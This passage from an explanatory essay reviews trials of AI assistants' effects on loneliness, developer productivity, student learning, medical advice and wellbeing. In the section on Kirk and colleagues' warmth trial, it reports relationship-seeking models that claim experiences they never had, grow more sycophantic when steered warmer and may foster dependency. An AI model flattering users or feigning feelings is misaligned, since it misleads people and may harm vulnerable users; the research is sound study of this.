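A bookkeeper who would lose half a day's work each week without her assistant would probably turn down $40 to give it up, so it is unsurprising that those who took part worked about as many hours without AI as with it. Hours are also a weak measure because someone can work the same eight hours and finish less. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much people got done.

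The bias in the estimated effect on loneliness could go either way. Ben, the widower with the companion chatbot, might refuse the money because those conversations are most of his company. If he did stop using the chatbot, he might go back to his choir and gain more than anyone in the trial, or he might sit alone in the evenings and feel worse. We can't learn which from an experiment that excludes people like him.

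Offering more money would bring in more people who need a high price to abstain. If Zhao and colleagues offered some participants $40 and others $200, they could see whether the effect is different among those who need the higher payment. They would also have to watch for the effect of the money itself. In this experiment, people who abstained for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group.

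### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things. Anthropic found almost no link between the amount of use and satisfaction with life, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that stopping had no effect on general wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues did find an effect on loneliness, but Anthropic wrote its own questions about relationships, and these may not detect a change of a tenth of a standard deviation.

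Another explanation is that the harm may not depend on how much people use an assistant. In the deactivation experiment, the amount of time people normally spent with AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness fell when they stopped. Suppose that people with an assistant stop asking colleagues small questions, whether they use it for 20 minutes a day or two hours. Giving it up would bring those exchanges back, but a survey comparing light users with heavy ones would find no difference. A harm of this kind could exist among Claude users without showing up in Anthropic's correlations.

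People who had been on ChatGPT for longer became less lonely when they stopped using it, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it. But Zhao and colleagues didn't randomise how long people had been users, so early adopters may also have had more friends to turn to. Anthropic found no relation between wellbeing and how long people had used Claude, though early adopters may have had more money or better jobs to begin with, and people who tried Claude and disliked it had left before the survey.

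How people spend the extra time probably matters too. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, many of the conversations were personal, and an extra hour of talking to ChatGPT about feelings may have different causes and effects from an extra hour of debugging with Claude. That could be why longer use was associated with loneliness in one group but not in the other. The trial also used the ChatGPT of early 2025, and today's models behave differently.

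Of these studies, the deactivation experiment provides the best evidence on how giving up AI would affect existing users' loneliness, because it assigned people to stop at random. It suggests that regular ChatGPT users who don't mind stopping would probably be a little less lonely for at least a few weeks if they did. That doesn't mean they would be better off overall. None of these studies measured whether people did better work, passed more exams or got better medical advice, and benefits like these could outweigh a tenth of an SD of added loneliness.

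## Can people tell whether an assistant helped them at work, in study or with their health?

Users usually know whether an assistant gave them an answer, but they are often wrong about whether it saved them time or taught them anything. In some trials they thought the assistant had helped when it had left them worse off. In others they correctly thought it had helped but underestimated how much. They judge more accurately when they can check the result quickly and know roughly how well they would have done without the assistant.

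### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and what risks they pose, tested this with skilled programmers in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

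Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, but after the trial they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Before the trial, they had expected a 24% cut. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

The developers themselves reported how long they had spent on each task, and these times contradicted their view of how much difference AI made. Their forecasts did help predict which tasks would take longer, correlating with the reported times at .64 with AI and .59 without. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

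Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the assistant, waiting for it, checking its output and idling. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also found that the work took less effort with AI. That could help explain their mistake, since easier work may seem to take less time, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

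The data are consistent with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from the 20% saving that the developers believed they had made. AI may still have helped on most tasks, despite the average slowdown. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data and calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of tasks. If it saved ten minutes on each of eight tasks but added 90 minutes to each of two others, a developer would be right to remember that it usually helped, even though she lost 100 minutes overall.

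### What happened with newer tools

The trial tested early-2025 tools on developers who knew their projects extremely well, and those projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took new recruits 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

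METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. It believes developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

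A refusal to work without AI shows only that someone believes it helps, and the developers in the first trial believed that too. A little evidence suggests that such beliefs had become more accurate, at least about which tasks suit AI. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 6% across all tasks and by 12% on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

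Researchers can avoid refusals to work without AI by giving everyone AI and randomising the model. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. They used either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, making it about 1.8 times as fast. That is strong progress for one generation of tools on this task, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saved compared with working without AI.

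### Faster at what?

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more value they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be right. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard adds little value if her project hardly needs one and she wouldn't have built it without AI.

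Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR turn this into a general rule, which Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents* summarises:

Speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones people did before they had AI, and new tasks are the ones they choose once they have it. If AI lets a researcher make dashboards 16 times faster but doesn't speed up her other work, her speed-up is 1 on a week of her old tasks and 16 on a week of dashboards. The gain in the value of her work is somewhere between those two figures. People who think of their current work when asked how much AI helps them will tend to report a figure near the top of that range.

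METR also doubts some of the answers about value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Knowing about it may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too low.

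The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In the same investigation, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that staff overestimated their productivity sixfold. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's figure very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little thought and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's.

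### More code, slightly more software

The gap between how fast a person works and how fast the product progresses is easiest to see in software, where each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

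| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The study did not randomise who adopted the tools, and developers may adopt one just as they begin a busy project, which could bias the results. To limit this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on tools that don't use AI. Even without these checks, such a bias would not easily explain why the effect shrinks so steeply from one row to the next.

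Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If x is how many times more material arrives than before, and people put in the same effort, their estimates imply:

Output of the next stage = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code then produces 1.43 times as much output at the next stage. Ten times as much code produces 1.59 times as much output, and adding even more code barely raises that figure. After several such stages, little of the original gain is left. Demirer and colleagues fitted these numbers to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents do better than the formula predicts because they also take over some of the later stages, so the gap may narrow as agents improve.

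Demirer and colleagues also looked at what happened to the finished software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received about as many ratings in their first three months as before the surge. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser continued to fall. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

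Lines of code and commits measure activity, and releases measure output, but neither is a benefit until the software does something for someone. Downloads and ratings come closer to measuring benefit, but they measure engagement with the app and can miss useful software. A program that one family uses to manage a relative's medicines may be very valuable and never get ten ratings. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, the amount of code a developer now produces is the least important measure in the table for judging AI, even though it changed the most.

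### OpenAI's scorecard

Companies that buy AI face the same choice of what to count. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by its chief financial officer Sarah Friar, argues that they should stop judging it by adoption, such as licences bought and active users, and judge it by "work accomplished". They should pick one kind of work, define what counts as done, and calculate:

Cost per successful task = full cost ÷ tasks that met the required quality

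The full cost includes the price of the model, staff time, checking, retries and corrections. If a firm spends $400 on AI and $1,600 on staff time to review 100 contracts, and 80 of the reviews are good enough, each good review costs $25.

This is much better than counting active users, and it includes the cost of the time people spend correcting the assistant. But the $25 isn't compared with anything. If a lawyer would have reviewed each contract for $40, the firm saves $15 on each. If nobody would have reviewed them because they were routine, the firm may have spent $2,000 for very little benefit. Friar does ask how much time AI gives back to people, but that depends on what would have happened without it. A firm can't find that out by counting finished tasks, but it could by sending some contracts, chosen at random, to lawyers without AI.

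Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* points out that OpenAI's models are among the most expensive, so the company gains if customers look at results instead of prices. This is a reason to check OpenAI's figures but not to reject the measure, because a customer could use the same calculation to find that a cheaper model is good enough.

### What students think they learned

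At work, the finished task is often what matters, but a student's exercise is valuable mainly for what she learns by doing it, which she can't see as easily. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the high-school trial in Turkey described earlier. One group practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, another with a version set up as a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. The table compares the two AI groups with the third, in practice and in the unaided exam. PsyPost reports the students' views.

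| Version | Practice score | Exam score | What students thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as the others |
| Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done significantly better |

Students with plain GPT-4 did not notice that they did worse than they would have with ordinary practice, and students with the tutor believed they did better when they had not. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students who used AI were overconfident. A school that surveyed its students would have been right to conclude that the tutor was better than plain GPT-4, but wrong to conclude that plain GPT-4 was harmless or that the tutor improved on ordinary practice.

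The students' mistake was understandable, because getting problems right is normally good evidence of learning and their practice scores had gone up. But those scores partly reflected what the assistant could do. Ana makes the same mistake when she gives the evening of full solutions a thumbs up.

Other studies also find that AI improves students' assignments more than their unaided results. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes an experiment in which 148 students learned to write mathematical proofs. Those with an AI tutoring system got significantly better homework marks but not significantly better exam results. If the groups were equal in size, Lehr's rule implies that the study could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so a modest gain in exam results remains possible.

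Surveys may also fail to detect changes in how students study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* contrasts surveys that showed little change with records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which they can easily paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters. High-school students' time fell by 31.3%, while fifth-graders' did not detectably change. The researchers compared these problems with ones that require students to work on an interactive graph, where a chatbot is less help. They also examined assessment results and concluded that students had learned less, rather than simply become more efficient.

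### When an AI tutor works

AI can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 participants, people given ChatGPT's hints improved by 17% on mathematics tests, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The gains were larger than with hints written by human tutors, but that difference could have been due to chance. In the British trial of Google's LearnLM, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the AI tutor, supervised by humans, helped pupils correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did. Both studies measured learning soon after the help, and the LearnLM researchers say that finding out whether the gains last would take months of follow-up.

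In the 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI may have done better in their unaided tests because they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. An assistant that does the typing may leave students more time for the subject, but they lose practice if it also does the thinking. This could explain why the gains lasted only among those who used the AI as a tutor.

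Students with AI in that trial also enjoyed learning more, and on average they learned more. In the Turkish trial, students were satisfied with their own learning but showed either no gain or a loss. A student therefore can't judge from a pleasant session whether she has learned.

### When the model knows the answer and the user doesn't

An assistant may have the right medical knowledge without the user benefiting from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people had help from one of three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The comparison group could use any source they normally would, such as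 a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group on either measure.

Much of the models' knowledge never reached the users. Users often left out details that the models needed, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, so users had to choose between them. Someone who mentions stomach pain, but not that it comes after fatty meals, may never hear about gallstones. If gallstones do appear in a list of four possible causes, she needs some medical knowledge to pick them out. So an assistant can seem knowledgeable and attentive but leave her no better informed than a search would.

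The participants were imagining symptoms, so people with real ones might describe them more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. To find out, researchers have to test the person and the assistant together. A higher score for the model alone wouldn't show it, since the 2024 models already scored almost 95% on naming conditions when tested alone.

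Patients also get misleading feedback. Most minor illnesses pass without treatment, so someone who follows an assistant's advice to rest will usually recover, and may credit the advice. Someone told to ignore a symptom that needed attention may not find out for months that the advice was wrong.

### Why the mistakes are hard to notice

In all three fields, people can't see how they would have done without the assistant, so they judge by what they can observe, such as how easy the work felt or how good the finished page looks.

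Errors also tend to surface after people have formed their opinion. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask AI for a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six. The second appears to have saved 84 minutes, but whoever relies on the two wrong figures will pay for some of that time. Lijo suggests calculating how expensive an error has to be before the tool stops being worthwhile:

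Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it is worth using if the average extra error takes less than ten hours to fix (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes). A wrong colour on a slide may take less time than that, but a wrong figure in a tax return may take more.

People who trust an assistant too much will seem to gain the most, because they spend the least time checking. In Lijo's model of checking, suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. A worker who thinks the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does may spend about 12 minutes less on each task than a worker who judges the error rate correctly. After counting the time she or someone else spends dealing with the extra errors, she has a net loss of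 33.5 minutes per task. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but for any reasonable pattern of checking, too much trust makes work look faster and lets more errors through.

Lijo cites a study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but was just beyond what the AI did well. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or may have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment. Checking can also reduce the time AI saves. OpenAI announced that models could do a set of professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed each result and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster.

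In programming, some of the extra work an AI assistant creates comes later, when its code is rewritten. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that code written by AI agents was changed more after it was added than code written by people. Some of those changes may be normal development in fast-moving projects, but a developer who judges the agent on the day it finishes can't take any later changes into account.

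### When people judge correctly

Users sometimes underestimate the benefit. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished in 56% less time, but *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they estimated the gain at only about 35%. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) adds that the programmers who had used Copilot were willing to pay significantly more for a new version than those who had worked without it.

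That task was short and self-contained, and the programmers could see from automatic tests when the server worked. They didn't have to fit their code into a million lines of other people's work or change it the following week. Many of them probably also knew roughly how long such a job takes by hand. Experience alone evidently doesn't make people good at judging an assistant, since METR's developers had far more of it and still misjudged the effect. But they worked in much harder conditions, on large, complex projects with high standards and many unwritten requirements.

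In research on coding assistants, perceived benefits still look better than measured ones. The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found mostly positive results, but neutral and negative results were far more common among objective measures than among measures of perceived gains. Some of this difference may not be error, since a programmer who says that AI makes her more productive may mean that her work has become less tedious, which she can judge better than someone timing her.

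People can also make their own comparison by sometimes working without the assistant. For a few months, the bookkeeper could toss a coin each Monday to decide whether to use her assistant on that week's invoices, and record her hours and any errors found later. Ana could test herself in ten minutes by trying one new problem with the assistant closed. If she can't solve it, she will find out that evening, rather than in her exam three weeks later, that she can't yet do this kind of problem on her own.

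## What happens when all three are measured in the same people?

When one study finds that people like an assistant and another finds that it doesn't help them, the results may differ because the studies recruited different people. Two British trials from 2025 avoid this problem by asking the same participants what they thought of an assistant, whether they wanted more of it or acted on its advice, and how they were doing weeks later. In both trials, the version that influenced people more left them no better off than the alternative. Trials of therapy chatbots have found some benefits, mostly when the comparison group received no help.

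### A dial for warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what they call relationship-seeking AI. Such a model jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences it can't have had, confides in users and acts as if it cares about them. They used a steering vector to change this behaviour by small, exact amounts.

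As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer while the model is running:

Steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how warm the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is warm and personal, and at −1 it is cool and formal.

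To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of examples, each with a warm reply and a cool one. If a user mentions a row with her brother, for instance, the warm reply might say the assistant had been worrying about her, and the cool one might list three ways to settle a family dispute. They then trained the vector so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cool ones more likely. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model at five settings from −1 to 1.

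The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or cool, because users can persuade a model to abandon such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the setting went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Participants who got a warm version therefore probably got more agreement too. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raises ratings by itself, so it may account for part of the effect attributed to warmth.

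### Twenty conversations or one

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a setting, a topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

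Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions within each sample, but not to the samples themselves, so a difference between the month-long group and the single-session group may only reflect who signed up for each.

After every conversation, participants rated the model from "boring" to "engaging" on a scale from 0 to 100. This rating measures reported satisfaction, even though it uses the word "engaging". Kirk and colleagues set the number and length of the conversations and paid participants, so the study can't show which version people would have used more. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ between versions, but payment gave participants a reason to continue even if they found the chatbot boring. The researchers also had participants discuss each week whether they would continue with the study, and plan to report those results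 separately.

### The warm version's advantage shrank

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session, or almost 7 points over the month. Slightly more than half of that change came from the higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions.

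Ratings peaked at a moderate setting and fell when the model became very warm. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own at a setting of 0.28. That is not far from 0.5, the setting that had the strongest effects in the trial.

Participants did, however, find the warm and cool versions equally helpful. The difference was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and this did not change over the month. So people didn't simply give a higher score on every question to the version they enjoyed more. A company that asked only whether users liked the model would prefer the warm version, even though ratings of helpfulness would give it no reason to.

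### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together because people want more of what they enjoy. But someone can keep seeking a thing that pleases them less and less, as can happen with gambling or drugs. Parfit's imaginary drug is an extreme case. Liking without wanting is more ordinary, as when someone loves a film but doesn't want to see it again.

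This is one way ratings and return visits can diverge. Ratings mostly reflect liking, while return visits reflect wanting, along with habit and need.

To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they were that their conversations were over. People with the warm versions scored 6.0 points higher on this "separation distress" than those with the cool ones. At the end of the month, the warm group also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, after adjusting for their initial ratings. In the single-session sample, warmth had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, which suggests that one conversation is not enough to change it.

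Sadness also increased over the month in every condition, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. But the increase came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Someone finishing an evening class may be saddest in the last week, even if the lessons have become less exciting, without being dependent on the class. The trend over time is therefore weaker evidence of unhealthy wanting than the difference between versions, since everyone's conversations ended on the same schedule whichever version they used.

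The clearest behavioural test came after the last session. Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the rest. But the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cool ones overall. Moderately warm models got the most, and the coldest model also got many. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though participants were not randomly assigned to those two samples.

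### Four profiles and one person in 23

An average can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant: whether their ratings of the model as likeable and engaging rose or fell, and whether their separation distress rose or fell. This gives four profiles:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants | Researchers' interpretation |
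|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% | Engagement |
| Down | Down | 18.1% | Disengagement |
| Up | Down | 13.8% | Healthy satiation |
| Down | Up | 23.0% | Signs of dependency |

The last profile was more common among people with the warm versions. The researchers express this as a "number needed to harm", a figure from medicine:

Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the warm version − share affected with the cool version)

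The result was 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more would show falling liking and rising wanting. The reported figures are consistent with roughly 25% of people showing this profile with the warm version and 21% with the cool one. Most people with the profile would therefore have had it with the cool version too, so the result does not mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent or that the other 22 are unaffected. The figure was 11 when people who had a warm version and discussed emotional matters were compared with those who had a cool version and discussed politics.

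"Dependency" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly is grouped with someone whose changes were large. The rise in sadness in the last week also makes people more likely to be classified in one of the two profiles with rising wanting. The statistical evidence for the figure of 23 is modest, since the researchers tested only for an increase, and a test for a change in either direction would have given a borderline result.

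### No difference in health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between the warm and cool versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10).

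These ranges are narrow enough that the month-long trial would very probably have detected it if the warm versions had improved emotional health by even a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the cool ones. But every participant had a chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether either version was better than having no chatbot.

Participants felt better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cool one, by about 2.5 points out of 100. This difference shrank over the month. A hedonist would count it as a small benefit, but it was never large or lasting enough to show up in the health scores.

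The measures diverged more with the subject of the conversation than with warmth. Compared with people who discussed politics, those who discussed emotional matters found the model more engaging at first, but not over the whole month. They rated it 4.3 points less helpful, yet relied on it 8.6 points more and were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health ended 0.06 SD lower.

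Some of the difference in reliance comes from the questions. One asked whether participants wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, which suits people discussing their feelings better than people discussing politics. The effect on emotional health is also very small, and it may not mean that emotional conversations did harm. Compared with the single-session sample, people who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health, and people who discussed their feelings had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more useful, but this is a hypothesis because they didn't randomise who joined which sample.

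### Advice that most people followed

Many people ask an assistant for help with one problem rather than chatting with it every day for a month. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed a hobby or interest.

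Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, which usage logs would not record. About 60% of the control group, who had talked about their hobbies, also said they had followed its advice. Even among those who called their problem very severe, the figure was 62%. People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice, so following it seems to be weaker evidence that they found it valuable than the 75% figure alone would suggest.

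Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice had made people feel better, and answers did not differ between the two groups. People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, whether it was about hobbies or personal problems. Like any question about whether an assistant helped, this one measures satisfaction rather than benefit.

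The researchers combined answers to 90 questions about mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, on a scale where one unit is roughly one standard deviation. This is unsurprising, since they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about something that troubled them. By the follow-up, they scored only 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

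Advice on personal problems can't have been much better for people's general wellbeing than advice on hobbies. If following advice about a personal problem had raised wellbeing by 0.2 and following advice about a hobby had done nothing, then with three quarters of people following the advice, the first group would have ended about 0.15 ahead, which is well outside the range. Both kinds of advice may still have helped, since the trial had no group without a chatbot to compare against. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but they may have been readier to change their lives in the first place.

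A single wellbeing score could also miss the benefit someone wanted. A woman who asks how to deal with a difficult manager may handle the next meeting better, but that would barely change her average score across 90 questions. Three weeks is also a short time in which to find a better job.

One change to the model slightly raised all three measures. For half of those who discussed a problem, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o personal details, such as the person's age, questionnaire answers and what they had said about their situation. These people followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%), and those who followed it rated it slightly more highly. At the follow-up, the whole group's wellbeing was 0.05 higher than that of people whose model had no such details. Advice that fits someone's circumstances could plausibly be both more appealing and more useful. But this group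 did no better than the people who had talked about their hobbies.

### The two trials side by side

The table gives the difference between the first condition named in each row and the second. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Use or desire to return | Ratings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cool model, four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | Sadness when conversations end: +6.0 points. Wish for future AI companionship: +5.8 points | Engaging: +11 points at first, +4 at the end. Helpful: no difference | Emotional and social health: no difference |
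| Emotional or political conversations, four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | Reliance: +8.6 points. Wish for future AI companionship: +7.5 points | Engaging: no difference over the month. Helpful: −4.3 points | Emotional health: −0.06 SD |
| Personal advice or talk about hobbies, 20 minutes (Luettgau and colleagues) | Followed the advice: 75% against 60% | "Made you feel better": no difference | Wellbeing: slightly lower at first, no difference after two to three weeks |

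The first column differs in every row, while the outcomes differ little or not at all. Ratings fall in between and depend on the question. People rated the version they wanted more of as more pleasant, at least at first, but not as more helpful, so the helpfulness ratings were closer to the measured outcomes. This gives some support for asking users about usefulness instead of enjoyment, though the students in the Turkish trial show that people can be wrong about usefulness too.

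Neither trial measured voluntary use. They measured the wish for companionship and the decision to follow advice, which are both signs of influence, but a company that counts return visits might have found a different pattern. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues covered everyday use but didn't compare versions of an assistant.

### Would people in need benefit more?

A defender of these assistants could object that both trials tested them under conditions where benefits were unlikely to appear. Most participants were not ill, so they had little room to improve. They talked to the AI because a researcher asked them to, not because they needed support and had nobody else to call. Neither model was built for therapy, and both date from 2024, so a better model might give advice that makes more difference.

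These are good reasons not to extend the results to people with depression or to today's best models, but they limit conclusions about harm as well as benefit. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, and both teams say their results may not hold for vulnerable users. A newer model would not necessarily change the findings about warmth, which concern how a model behaves with people more than how much it knows.

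The better test is a trial of a purpose-built chatbot among people with symptoms. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 540 American adults who scored above a screening threshold for anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. For six weeks, some participants used Limbic Care, an app whose chatbot guides people through CBT exercises. The others got a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. The research team includes employees of Limbic, which makes the app.

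This trial did measure voluntary use. The researchers paid participants for answering weekly surveys and told them their pay didn't depend on using the app or the workbook. They logged every visit, asked people each week how useful and easy to use they found the material, and measured their symptoms. The app group opened their material 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long in it. Anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

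The gap in use may be smaller than it looks, because people could print the workbook and the log would not include time spent on the paper copy. The null result on symptoms is fairly solid, because McFadyen and colleagues planned the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 points on an anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21. The trial can't show whether either treatment worked, since some people would have improved anyway.

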